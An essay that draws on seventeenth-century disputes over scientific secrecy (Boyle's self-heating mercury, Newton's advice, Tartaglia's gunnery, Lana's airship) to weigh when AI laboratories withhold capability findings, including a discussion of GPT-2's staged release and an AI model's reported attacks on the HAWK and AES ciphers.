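# Withholding Dangerous AI Research: Lessons from Seventeenth-Century Disputes over Scientific Secrecy

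## How seventeenth-century natural philosophers shared and hid knowledge

Scientific secrecy is the practice of withholding all or part of a finding from others. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems practise it when they withhold a result that they judge could help an attacker. People who studied nature in seventeenth-century Europe faced similar choices, and their letters, journals and minute books record how they made them. They called themselves natural philosophers, and neither the word "scientist" nor the profession existed yet. A natural philosopher might be a gentleman of private means, like the Anglo-Irish chemist Robert Boyle, or a mathematician at a prince's court, like Galileo Galilei. Many were physicians or clergymen. Their field included astronomy, mechanics, anatomy and chemistry, as well as much that later scientists abandoned, such as alchemy.

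### Letters, a society and a journal

News of discoveries travelled mainly by letter. An astronomer who had observed a comet wrote to a friend abroad, the friend copied the passage to others, and a few well-connected people became hubs for this correspondence. Marin Mersenne, a friar, played this part in Paris in the 1630s, and Samuel Hartlib did so in London a little later. Letters suited people who wanted to share selectively. The writer chose the reader, could ask for silence, and could send one friend only the result and another the full method. But the writer could not control any copies that the first reader passed on.

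In 1660 a group of gentlemen who met weekly in London to discuss natural philosophy and perform experiments founded what became the Royal Society. Charles II granted it charters in 1662 and 1663, and in 1666 Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert set up a French counterpart, the Académie Royale des Sciences. The London society gave natural philosophers a regular audience, a secretary and minutes, so a claim made at a meeting had witnesses and a date.

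Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, started a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, in March 1665, two months after the first issue of the *Journal des Sçavans* in Paris. The journal was his personal property, according to the University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions*, though readers have associated it with the Society ever since. The Society took financial responsibility for it only in 1752. The first issue had sixteen pages. Seven of its ten items came from overseas, and only one, Robert Hooke's observation of a spot on Jupiter, came from the Society's own activity.

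The *Transactions* let anyone who could buy a copy and read English follow news that had earlier reached only people with the right correspondents. Oldenburg deliberately printed unfinished work and requests for confirmation as well as completed discoveries. The journal still depended on letters, since much of what he printed was extracts from them. The Society's fellows seem to have been reluctant to publish the results of their own experiments in it. In 1675 and 1676, about 60 per cent of its items, excluding book reports and notices, had never come up at a Society meeting.

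These institutions grew up among people with much older habits of concealment. The economic historian David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, describes a medieval outlook, both religious and political, that encouraged the learned to hide from ordinary people any knowledge that might give power over material things. Alchemists followed this rule most strictly, and continued to into the eighteenth century. Craft guilds also obliged members to protect the "mysteries" of their trade, and merchants kept new routes secret.

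Craft secrecy was less wasteful than it sounds, because masters passed their secrets on to apprentices and a technique did not die with its inventor. *States of Secrecy* (Vermeir and Margócsy 2012), a survey of research on secrecy, attributes this finding to Stephan Epstein. It also cites Pamela Long's argument that the guilds of late medieval towns were the first to treat knowledge as a kind of property. Patents offered little alternative to secrecy. Until the early eighteenth century, David notes, rulers used them mostly to reward craftsmen for bringing known techniques into new territories, not to encourage new inventions. Physicians kept the ingredients of the remedies they sold secret, because a patient who had the recipe could go to any apothecary.

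### Five reasons for concealment

Vermeir and Margócsy complain that historians too often explain secrecy as the protection of property for commercial or military gain. The early modern record shows at least five reasons for secrecy, and distinguishing them is useful because each implies a different answer about when the secret should end.

Of the reasons natural philosophers gave for secrecy, danger to the public is the closest to the modern reason for withholding AI research. When Boyle announced in the *Transactions* in 1676 that he had a mercury that grew hot when mixed with gold, he left out the recipe, partly because he feared what it might do in the wrong hands. But outsiders could rarely check this reason, since an alchemist with no recipe could give the same high-minded explanation for his silence as one with a dangerous recipe.

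A finding could also endanger its author. René Descartes had nearly finished *The World*, a treatise on physics in which the earth moves around the sun, when the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 for defending the earth's motion. Descartes learned of this when he asked for a copy of Galileo's book in Leiden and Amsterdam and was told that every copy had been burned in Rome. *Descartes' reaction to Galileo's conviction* (Hicks, 2025) reproduces part of the letter Descartes sent to Mersenne that November. He wrote that the news shocked him so much that "I almost decided to burn all my papers."

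Descartes kept the papers and put the treatise away. He thought the cardinals were wrong about the Bible's role as a source of scientific knowledge, and he did not accept that their ruling bound him as a matter of faith. He hoped Rome would reverse it so that he could publish. His refusal to publish depended on the Church's attitude, though Mersenne took it as final. It was also never complete, since he printed a summary of the suppressed physics in his *Discourse on the Method* in 1637. The treatise itself appeared in 1664, fourteen years after his death. The danger lay entirely in how the authorities would respond to him, and he never believed that the contents could hurt a reader.

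Priority, meaning recognition as the first to make a discovery, gave philosophers a reason to delay even harmless findings. Someone who announced incomplete work might see a rival finish it and take the credit. Galileo protected some of his telescopic discoveries of 1610 by first circulating them as anagrams. Mario Biagioli, in *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012), adds that discoverers also feared that an editor or referee could appropriate a manuscript, or that a patent clerk could leak an application. On this view, such secrecy protects people who intend to publish from the risks of publishing.

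For profit, the Chamberlens, a London family of surgeons and physicians, hid an effective obstetric forceps from other practitioners for most of the seventeenth century, although it could have saved mothers and infants they never attended. Vermeir and Margócsy report that from the sixteenth century the Spanish empire also used secrecy to protect its monopoly on transatlantic trade, and that colonial powers generally controlled the movement of maps, useful plants and skilled people.

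The last reason, standing among initiates, is the least familiar today. Initiates are the people admitted to a secret, and being admitted could matter to them as much as the secret itself. The alchemist George Starkey told his secrets to Boyle and withheld them from other alchemists. Boyle was also paying for Starkey's work in the early 1650s, according to Matthiessen's *The Rise of Cryptographic Metaphors in Boyle*, so by confiding in him Starkey acknowledged a patron as well as a friend. Vermeir and Margócsy describe a longer chain, in which Oldenburg sent Hartlib a secret to tell to Boyle alone, on the understanding that Boyle would tell only his sister, Lady Ranelagh, who knew how to keep a secret. Each recipient learned something about nature and also learned that they were among the few chosen to hear it.

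### The historians' dispute over openness and secrecy

For much of the twentieth century, the standard view was that the new institutions ended these habits. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton made the free communication of discoveries one of the four norms of science and treated secrecy as its opposite. He quoted with approval the physicist J. D. Bernal, who had written that modern science grew up as its practitioners rejected secrecy as an ideal. Vermeir and Margócsy point out that Merton published this in an anti-fascist journal during the Second World War, and meant it partly as a parallel between science and democracy. He was describing what scientists owed each other and had not gone through the archives to see what they did.

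David, too, sees a break with an earlier ethos of secrecy, which he places in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, but he argues that new ideas about nature did not cause it by themselves. His explanation begins with the princes and nobles who often supported natural philosophers. These patrons wanted useful services, such as better maps and ballistics, and the prestige of keeping brilliant people at court. A useful discovery was sometimes worth most if nobody else had it, but one meant to bring glory had to be public.

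As natural philosophy then became more mathematical, princes could no longer tell good practitioners from frauds, and backing a fraud or a heretic brought public embarrassment or worse. Patrons therefore relied on other experts, who could judge only work they had seen, so philosophers who wanted a reputation had to disclose their work. Europe's political division strengthened this incentive. Many courts competed for the same people and few paid enough to secure anyone's exclusive service, so it made sense for philosophers to be known everywhere. David contrasts Europe with imperial China, which had the talent but, under a single political authority, failed to institutionalise open science.

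David supports this account with historical examples and economic theory. Drawing on other historians' studies of court life, he describes how Galileo urged his patron, Cosimo II de' Medici, to give superior telescopes to the other rulers of Europe so that they could see for themselves the moons of Jupiter that Galileo had named after the Medici. He also cites the algebraists of the mid-sixteenth century, who announced new techniques by letter, set each other public problems and held open contests. The economic theory shows why patronage would have rewarded disclosure, but it does not measure how much people disclosed. David does not claim that the Royal Society invented the practice of disclosure. He cites counts of about 2,500 learned societies founded in Europe between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century and most with interests far wider than science.

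Vermeir (2012), in *Openness versus secrecy*, objects to the classical view that openness is simply the absence of secrecy. He counts David and the historian William Eamon among its representatives, and Eamon's *From the secrets of nature to public knowledge* (1985) is an early statement of it. Vermeir argues that both openness and secrecy take effort, and that one person can pursue both in a single act. A book that nobody can obtain is hardly open, even if its author conceals nothing. The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher, for example, relied on his order's network to carry his books as far as Africa and the Americas.

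His evidence consists of practices that fit neither heading. In 1677 the German writer Johann Christoph Kohlhans printed a message in a book that anyone could buy, but tried to protect it by using languages few of his readers would know. Isaac Newton circulated mathematical work in manuscript to selected readers and left some techniques out of his printed works, so he could believe that he had made his results public while rivals accused him of secrecy. Boyle condemned the idea that nature's secrets belonged to an elite, but kept alchemical secrets himself. In the 1670s Oldenburg printed two essays on vitriol, or sulphuric acid, in the *Transactions* and identified their author only as a fellow of the Society who practised chemistry. Unlike general readers, fellows who had recently heard Daniel Coxe read a paper on vitriol could guess that he was the author.

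Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Vermeir and Margócsy argue that secrecy sorts people into ranks, and that this can matter more than the knowledge concealed. Their evidence includes the confidences of Starkey and Oldenburg. They also observe that alchemists who traded secrets were often disappointed by what they got in return, and that printed "books of secrets" were among the most popular products of the early press. Both facts are hard to explain if a secret is valuable only for its content. A few well-documented friendships show that secrets could confer rank, but not how often this was their main purpose, and Vermeir and Margócsy call for closer historical study of particular cases.

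David and Vermeir disagree partly because they interpret the same events differently. Both discuss the mathematical challenge, in which a mathematician published a problem and invited others to solve it. David considers it a form of disclosure, since it exposed claims of skill to a public test. Vermeir stresses that the challenger published the problem but guarded the solution, so that only the best practitioners could reach it. Both descriptions are accurate. David explains persuasively why a reputation came to depend on showing one's work, especially in mathematics and astronomy, where a result brought more fame than practical benefit. His argument is weaker for chemistry and medicine, where a recipe could be worth money. Vermeir's mixed picture fits the evidence of what individuals did from day to day better. It is also more useful to anyone deciding what to withhold now, because it reflects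 the many options natural philosophers had between printing everything and burning their papers.

### What an AI laboratory can withhold

An AI laboratory faces a similar range of options when it has a capability finding, meaning evidence that an AI system can do something, or a result the system has produced, that other people could use. Suppose a laboratory's model finds a way to break into a common type of server. The result is that the weakness exists. The method is how the staff got the model to find it, including their instructions, the tools they supplied and any special training. The evidence is whatever would convince an outsider, such as test records or a working attack. The model is the system itself, and anyone who can run it may be able to produce similar findings. The laboratory can withhold any of these while releasing others, as Boyle did when he published a result without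 its recipe. The closest seventeenth-century equivalent to the model is perhaps a superior instrument, like the telescopes that Galileo wanted his patron to send to other rulers. Outsiders may still learn something even if the laboratory withholds all four. Vermeir and Margócsy recount that British and American physicists agreed among themselves in 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and that a year later the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred from the Americans' silence that an atomic bomb might be possible.

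## Judging whether a finding is dangerous enough to withhold

Before a laboratory chooses which part of a finding to withhold, it has to judge whether the danger justifies withholding anything. Four early modern writers faced this judgement and explained their decisions in print. John Wilkins and Robert Boyle defended publication. The Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, writing a century before them, first burned his work and later published part of it. Francesco Lana de Terzi, a Jesuit, printed the design of a flying ship along with a warning of what it could do to cities.

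### Ciphers and medicines: the case for publishing

Wilkins, who later chaired the founding meeting of the Royal Society, published *Mercury, or the Secret and Swift Messenger* in 1641, the year before the English Civil War broke out. The historian David Kahn calls it the first book in English on cryptography. It also describes ways of signalling over long distances, such as with two different bells or with musket and cannon shots. At the end of the book, Wilkins answered the objection that it would serve plotters and spies.

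John Wilkins rejected his opponents' rule that the mere possibility of abuse obliges an inventor to keep silent. The University of Cambridge's *Bishop John Wilkins* quotes his conclusion that if people had to conceal every useful invention liable to abuse, "there is not any Art or Science which might be lawfully profest." People can abuse any art or science, so the rule would outlaw them all. Hardly anyone would accept that result, so the possibility of abuse cannot be a sufficient reason for silence.

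The argument is valid, but it only rules out a blanket ban, which is less than Wilkins needed. It leaves open whether some inventions are so much better suited to harm than to good that their inventors should conceal them. About ciphers, Wilkins added that a reader who learns how to deceive also learns how to detect deception. The contents of *Mercury* partly support him. He showed how to break simple substitution ciphers, in which each letter always becomes the same other letter or symbol, and this could help an official who had intercepted a plotter's message. But Wilkins also recommended nulls, meaningless symbols that make a cipher harder to break, which could help the plotter. His argument did not settle the factual question of whether the official or the plotter gained more.

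In 1655, Boyle invited "all true lovers of Virtue and Mankind" to share their medical secrets and recipes freely. His plea, an appeal to charity, appeared anonymously in *Chemical, Medicinal, and Chyrurgical Addresses*, a collection of pieces addressed to Samuel Hartlib. A physician who keeps a remedy secret can treat only his own patients, while a published recipe can help sick people he will never meet. Few people could turn a fever remedy into a weapon, so there was little reason to withhold one except to protect the owner's income.

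Few capability findings are as harmless as a fever remedy, but Boyle's plea is still useful to a laboratory. When a discussion starts with attackers, it is easy to forget what people lose if they would have used a finding well but never hear of it. Boyle himself withheld the recipe for his mercury in 1676, and Newton wanted him to say even less. His plea and his secrecy are compatible if he judged each case by its likely consequences and did not regard openness as a duty in itself.

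Hartlib's collection also contains a commentary on an alchemical letter to King Edward. The commentator asks the reader to keep the text secret, or show it only to a trusted friend, and admits filling earlier works with contradictions to conceal the art. A bookseller at the west end of St Paul's nonetheless sold the collection to the public.

### Tartaglia's burned papers

In 1531 a gunner in Verona asked his friend Tartaglia how to aim a cannon for the greatest range. Tartaglia had never fired a gun, but he worked out that the barrel should point 45 degrees above the horizon. The following year two gunners bet on the question and tested it with a cannon in the countryside. The shot at 45 degrees went 1,972 perches (of six Veronese feet each), and the shot at 30 degrees went 1,872. Tartaglia went on to study how range changes with elevation, so that a gunner could calculate every other shot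 from a single trial. He also investigated incendiary mixtures.

Tartaglia then stopped working on gunnery, and he explained why in the letter that opens his *Nova scientia* (1537). *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments* (Valleriani, 2013) prints the letter in Italian and English. Tartaglia reasoned that better gunnery would harm his neighbours and might even destroy the human species. Christians would suffer most, because they were always at war with one another. He concluded that anyone who perfected such an art deserved heavy punishment from God and from other people. He tore up and burned his calculations, and refused to reveal what he still remembered to friends or for money. He had known war since boyhood. According to the University of Oxford, he was wounded in the face when the French sacked Brescia in 1512, and the resulting speech defect gave him the nickname Tartaglia,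 "stammerer."

By 1537 he had changed his mind. He saw "the wolf," meaning the Ottomans, preparing to enter the Christian flock, and he no longer thought it right to keep the knowledge hidden. He even regretted having abandoned the research. He did not claim that gunnery had become any less deadly, but he now expected it to be used against the Ottomans, and he wanted Christians to be better prepared both to attack and to defend themselves.

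This reasoning requires that knowledge reach only one side, and a printed book cannot ensure that. Tartaglia meant his for "every Christian," but anyone who could get a copy and read Italian could learn from it, and printers reissued it until 1606. He printed only three of the five books he had promised. The fourth was to contain firing tables and the fifth was to cover incendiaries. He offered the contents of both to the Duke of Urbino, Venice's commander, in handwriting or by word of mouth. A gunner could have applied these parts most directly, so Tartaglia may have withheld them out of caution. But he wrote only that he had several reasons, and he discussed some of the same subjects in a 1546 book.

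He may also have overestimated the danger, because a gunner who relied on his tables might often have missed. The advice to aim at 45 degrees was sound enough to win the bet, but the tables would have depended on his theory of motion, which was largely Aristotle's. He believed, for instance, that the force of the shot and a heavy body's own weight could not move it at the same time, an idea later physicists rejected. When the two measured distances did not fit his calculations, he concluded that someone had measured badly or misinformed him, or that the gunners had loaded the cannon more carefully for the second shot.

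### Lana's airship

Lana's case raises the same doubt about whether the danger was real. In his *Prodromo* of 1670, he proposed to pump the air out of large, thin copper spheres so that they would rise and carry a boat. He wrote that the ship could hover over any city and land soldiers in it, and that private houses and ships at sea would not be safe either. He offered no defence against it. He concluded that God would never let the invention succeed, because it would throw civil government into disorder.

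Lana could publish both the design and the warning because he trusted God to prevent the harm. Someone who shares his other premises but does not expect God to intervene has a strong argument for concealing the design.

Lana's ship could not have flown. According to the Linda Hall Library, spheres thin enough to float would collapse under air pressure, but a cloth bag filled with hot air would have worked. His design was therefore harmless, but the general idea of a lighter-than-air craft was sound, and a cleverer reader could have started from it.

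Robert Hooke communicated the chapter to the Royal Society, where members heard it as *Latin translation of Lana's Prodromo Cap 6* (1679) at two meetings in May and June. He also published his own comments. In *Ready for Takeoff*, Tkaczyk (2007) quotes his reply to Lana's warning. Hooke granted that someone who believed in these terrible consequences might agree with Lana, but he disputed that the invention could do "any great harm" to the world's peaceful government. He was hardly neutral, having tried to build flying machines since his student days. Tkaczyk presents the remark as an answer to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz as well, but the passage in which Leibniz feared that flight would put human wickedness beyond control dates from 1710, after Hooke's death.

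### Weighing attackers against defenders

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such worries a general name. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the kinds he distinguished, a data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, and an attention hazard arises when publicity draws attackers to information that is already public. Accurate firing tables would have been a data hazard, while Lana's book was at most an idea hazard because its details were wrong.

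Bostrom's categories help people notice a danger, but they do not show whether publishing would do more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge that in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released the model in stages, at first withholding the larger versions. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after warning the maker. The critics argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed the knowledge to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

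Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments might be right for software and wrong for AI. They compare how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Where the zone lies depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made code mostly helps less skilled attackers, a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one, and a deep scientific insight can help even expert teams.

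Defenders gain from publication only if they did not already know of the problem, a good defence exists and they can afford to put it in place. Software makers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so publishing a software flaw often improves security. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key, published in 2003. The researcher who found it knew of no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear weapon.

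Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses exploited by many misuses of AI are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they are hard to fix. For example, criminals have stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They argue from selected examples and measure no actual misuse, so they give a good reason not to copy the habits of computer security, but they can't estimate how often publishing does harm. They also leave out the wider benefits of research, the kind Boyle had in mind, and say that a full decision must include them.

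Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable step is to exclude the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. A researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, five groups could all publish because each expects the other four to, even if every group would have preferred that none did. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the possibility that attackers will make the discovery themselves, which no agreement among researchers can prevent.

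*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that a developer can let people use a model through a service it controls without handing over the model, which gives it an option between releasing the model and locking it away. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asks critics of openly released models to show marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as web search. It found that research at the time was insufficient to establish marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This standard guards against exaggerated fears like those of Hooke's opponents, but it favours publication whenever the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new finding.

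A decision-maker can draw four practical questions from these arguments:

1. Is the effect real? The best evidence is a demonstration that someone else can repeat.
2. Does the finding help attackers or defenders more? The answer may differ for the result, the method, the evidence and the model.
3. Can defenders act on it? A remedy has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk.
4. Would others find it soon anyway? Attackers who would find it themselves reduce the value of silence. A rival laboratory's eagerness to publish is a reason to talk to the rival.

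### The HAWK and AES attacks

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results that suit these questions well. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a browser, for instance, check that a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that resist quantum computers, and nobody had yet put it into use. The other was a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for traffic between parties who share a key.

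Both attacks exploited mathematical weaknesses in the cryptographic designs themselves, unlike the many mistakes the model had earlier found in how programmers wrote cryptographic software. Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges. Two rounds of expert review over two years had missed the HAWK attack. It took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, with the model working under a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

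Anthropic could be more certain of its HAWK attack than of its AES attack. The HAWK attack runs fully on a computer, so anyone can test whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it requires the encrypted forms of 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect, so staff had to check the reasoning. The model had the idea within a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic also reported an attack on a reduced version of another cipher, LEA. That attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, but Anthropic postponed releasing the full details until it understood the results better. Doubt about whether a finding is correct can justify a delay even when the finding endangers nobody.

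Neither published attack gave criminals anything to use against real systems. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 units, a factor of about 67 million. That would be a serious weakness in a scheme people relied on, but nobody was using HAWK, and the larger versions remained impractical to break. The AES attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but both are far beyond anyone's means. Cryptographers benefit from both results, since NIST runs its competitions to expose weak candidates, and attacks on shortened ciphers help show how much safety margin the full versions have.

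Defenders could also act. HAWK's designers could abandon the scheme or double the size of its keys, which would restore its strength but remove much of its appeal. Users of AES did not have to do anything. Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list when it published the paper. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer reports a flaw privately to those who can repair it before making it public.

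The HAWK attack cost so little to find that another team with a comparable model might well have found it soon. In this case, that strengthens the case for publishing, because an attacker who found the weakness first could have kept quiet until governments and companies adopted HAWK, then used it.

Publishing the two attacks was therefore the right decision and an easy one. Whether to publish the method is harder to judge. Anthropic also released a record of the model's reasoning during the key step of the AES work, printed some of the researchers' instructions to it, and reported that people without specialist training had supervised the research. This information is itself a capability finding, and it applies to ciphers in use, many of which, by Anthropic's account, have had less scrutiny than they deserve. Designers can use it to test their own ciphers, and so can attackers who have the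 money and a strong enough model. The harmlessness of the HAWK and AES attacks gives a laboratory very little basis for predicting which group will use the method more.

### If the cipher were already in use

Anthropic did not say what it would do if a model broke cryptography that people depend on, and it called for academics, governments and industry to help answer that question. The same four questions have quite different answers in such a case.

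Checking the finding is itself risky because the most convincing evidence is a working attack, which is a weapon if the target is a deployed system. Every outside expert who examines the attack could leak it. Yet a laboratory that skips the check may set off an expensive emergency over a mistake. A careful check can also take a long time, as it did for the two researchers who spent a month on the AES result.

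Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders also depends on whether the attack is practical. Cryptographers could openly discuss an attack on full AES with little danger if it still required more messages than anyone could collect. But if a criminal could forge a bank's signature using rented computers, publishing the method would help the criminal immediately, while the bank would benefit only after replacing its signature scheme.

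The main difficulty is replacing a broken algorithm. Programmers can fix a mistake in cryptographic software by sending out an update. But a weakness in the mathematics affects every correct copy of the algorithm, so users have to move to a different one, and both ends of a connection have to support it before either can rely on it. Some devices are hard to update. A new cipher also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded under the old one. Valleriani describes a comparable delay in the sixteenth century, when improved metal guns upset a balance between attack and defence that had lasted for centuries. Architects restored it only after the 1530s, with a new design of bastion that cities had to build before it could protect them.

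When an algorithm is slow to replace, there is reason to keep its flaw from the public for longer, but the more likely others are to find the flaw, the sooner the replacement needs to begin. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote when few people outside the research community could have produced an original insight of this kind. With $100,000, 60 hours and a capable model, many more groups can now produce some of these insights. If one of them finds the flaw first and nobody has been warned, the attacker benefits, because the people who could replace the algorithm do not know that they need to. Telling nobody is therefore a poor choice for a practical attack on deployed cryptography, even when publishing the details at once would be worse.

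## Publishing a result while holding back the method

A discoverer can announce a result without revealing how to produce it, as Boyle did in 1676 with his mercury. We can learn a lot about partial publication from his paper, because he described his tests, identified two of his witnesses and explained why he would not reveal more. Newton then wrote a private letter about what Boyle should do next.

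### A mercury that grew hot with gold

Chemists disagreed about whether such a mercury could exist. Ordinary mercury soaks into gold without noticeably warming. Some alchemists claimed to have a finer kind that heated gold on contact, and connected it with the "philosophical mercury" that they hoped would turn other metals into gold. Most philosophers and physicians thought these alchemists were boasting. Boyle had questioned several who had travelled around Europe looking for such secrets, and each admitted that he had never seen one work. Others tried to convince Boyle with a sample, but it produced none of the promised heat.

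Boyle's own paper, *Of the Incalescence of Quicksilver with Gold, Generously Imparted by B. R*, appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions* dated 21 February 1675 (1676 by the modern calendar, because the English year then began in late March). "Incalescence" means growing hot. Boyle had reversed his initials, but this hid very little, and Newton named him without hesitation. Oldenburg printed the text in English and Latin in parallel columns. The historian Michael Hunter, Boyle's principal editor, says the journal never did this for any other paper. The Latin was for learned alchemists on the Continent, whose opinions Boyle wanted.

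Boyle wrote that he first obtained the mercury in about 1652. To rule out trickery, he tested it several times alone. He put finely powdered gold in his left palm, added the mercury and stirred with a finger of his right hand. The mixture became considerably hot, sometimes reaching its peak in about a minute. He used only a drachm of mercury at a time, roughly four grams, because he had little left. He guessed that the heat from a spoonful or two might have burned his hand or cracked a glass vial.

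He then tried to rule out other explanations. The metals might have felt hot only because they irritated his skin, so he held the mixture in paper and still felt the heat, though less strongly. Acid might also have been responsible, since he had used nitric acid to reduce the gold to powder and a trace might have stayed on it. He repeated the trial with bookbinders' gold leaf, which had been thinned only by beating, and again felt a sharp heat. Powdered silver produced no heat.

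Boyle also performed the experiment in other people's hands. Oldenburg mixed the ingredients himself and felt the heat in less than a minute. Viscount Brouncker, the president of the Royal Society, later succeeded too. Their trials made it hard to dismiss Boyle as deluded, but both men used mercury that Boyle had supplied, so they could confirm that his sample grew hot but not how he had made it or whether anyone else could.

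Boyle left out both the recipe and its source. According to Hunter, Boyle had received the recipe in 1652 from his American mentor, George Starkey. In the paper, Boyle credited God's blessing and his own trials instead.

Yet he told his readers a good deal. He warned that gold filings were too coarse for the test, and explained how to prepare gold that would work. He reported that the mercury kept its power after he repeatedly distilled it from gold, and that one sample still worked after three or four years in storage. He even told people seeking such a mercury what he called a secret, that they could make it in more than one or two ways, some using antimony and a metal such as iron, and others using neither. An experienced alchemist could learn from the paper that the mercury existed, how to recognise it and which ingredients were worth trying.

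Boyle gave several reasons for stopping there, and danger was not the first. He suspected that someone had stolen much of his supply. The only assistant he trusted to make more had died, and he had lost interest in such a troublesome preparation. He also dreaded the letters he would receive, because a weakness in his hand prevented him from answering them himself and he thought it unfit to dictate to a secretary on such a subject.

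Boyle only then turned to the public risk. He asked Oldenburg to find out whether skilled and judicious people thought the mercury's benefits in medicine would outweigh the "political inconveniences" if it proved to be of the best kind and fell "into ill hands." He considered himself obliged to keep silent until he knew their opinion. He did not explain the inconveniences, but he most likely meant the effects on a kingdom's money, and on the balance between princes, if somebody could manufacture gold.

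### Newton's letter to Oldenburg

Newton answered on 26 April 1676, the day after he read the paper. He predicted that many people's fingers would "itch" to have Boyle's recipe, and that some would demand it by citing the good it might do in the world. He thought Boyle, having already revealed so much, was wise to say no more. The University of Oxford's Newton Project has published the complete letter.

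Newton first argued that Boyle's mercury was probably of little use. He supposed that it contained particles of some metal, coarser than those of the mercury itself. When these entered the gold, they shook its parts violently and produced the heat that had surprised Boyle's witnesses. He thought acids behaved in the same way. The sharp particles in nitric acid heat many of the things they dissolve, while plain water dissolves things with hardly any warmth. Since acids of that kind were of little use in medicine or in making anything grow, he guessed that the same would be true of Boyle's mercury.

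Newton then gave a reason for secrecy that did not depend on the theory. Others who knew how to prepare such a mercury had concealed it, so it might be "an inlet to something more noble", which nobody could reveal without "immense dammage to the world if there should be any verity" in the Hermetic writers, the alchemists who traced their art to the legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus. Newton trusted that Boyle would keep "high silence" until he learned the consequences, either from his own experience or from a true Hermetic philosopher, whose judgement Newton thought should count for more than everyone else's. He added that such philosophers claimed to understand things besides the transmutation of metals, but he did not name them. He finished by asking Oldenburg to keep the letter private.

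Newton doubted that the mercury was useful, questioned whether true Hermetic philosophers existed, and allowed that the alchemical writers might be bragging. He still recommended silence because the possible damage was so large. Boyle could publish the recipe later but could never take it back once it was published, so waiting was reasonable if the delay did little harm and he had some means of settling the doubt.

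Newton's evidence of danger was weak. He relied on other people's silence, but alchemists kept quiet for many reasons, including profit, standing and having nothing to reveal. Boyle had been more careful. He had found an allegorical description of what seemed to be his mercury in an alchemical book, but it did not mention that the mercury grew hot with gold. He suspected that such writers either did not know of this property or thought it unfit to mention, and he did not decide which, whereas Newton's letter considers only the second explanation.

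The better of Boyle's two ways to settle his doubt was to run more experiments, although he had already known of the mercury for 24 years. Consulting a true Hermetic philosopher was hopeless, because Boyle would have had to recognise one, and an impostor could claim the same knowledge. If no such philosopher existed, Boyle might have stayed silent indefinitely.

### What the silence protected

Boyle had published partly to get advice, but Hunter finds it unclear how much useful advice he received. Newton's letter had a clearer effect. By Hunter's account, Oldenburg took the hint, and the *Transactions* never printed anything like the paper again. Newton's private worry about an unprinted recipe thus seems to have discouraged the journal from publishing on the subject at all.

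The paper put a credible claim on record and gave other alchemists a procedure for testing their own mercury. It was most helpful to those who already had a promising sample but did not know what to look for. If the mercury had been dangerous, Boyle should have worried about these readers, since they were the closest to making it. Withholding the recipe did much more to stop beginners than to stop readers who were already close.

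Boyle's mercury could not have caused the harm that he and Newton feared. Gold is an element, and chemical operations rearrange atoms without changing one element into another, so no mercury he prepared could have turned lead into gold. His silence therefore did not protect any kingdom's currency and should not be counted as a success of secrecy.

Boyle's secrecy did make it harder to discover that there was nothing to fear. If he had printed the recipe, chemists across Europe could have made the mercury, felt the heat and found that no gold followed. Some would have blamed their own technique, as disappointed alchemists often did, so the belief might have survived for a while. Withholding any finding because of what it might lead to has the same weakness, since the people who could show that the fear is mistaken are often among those who do not have the details.

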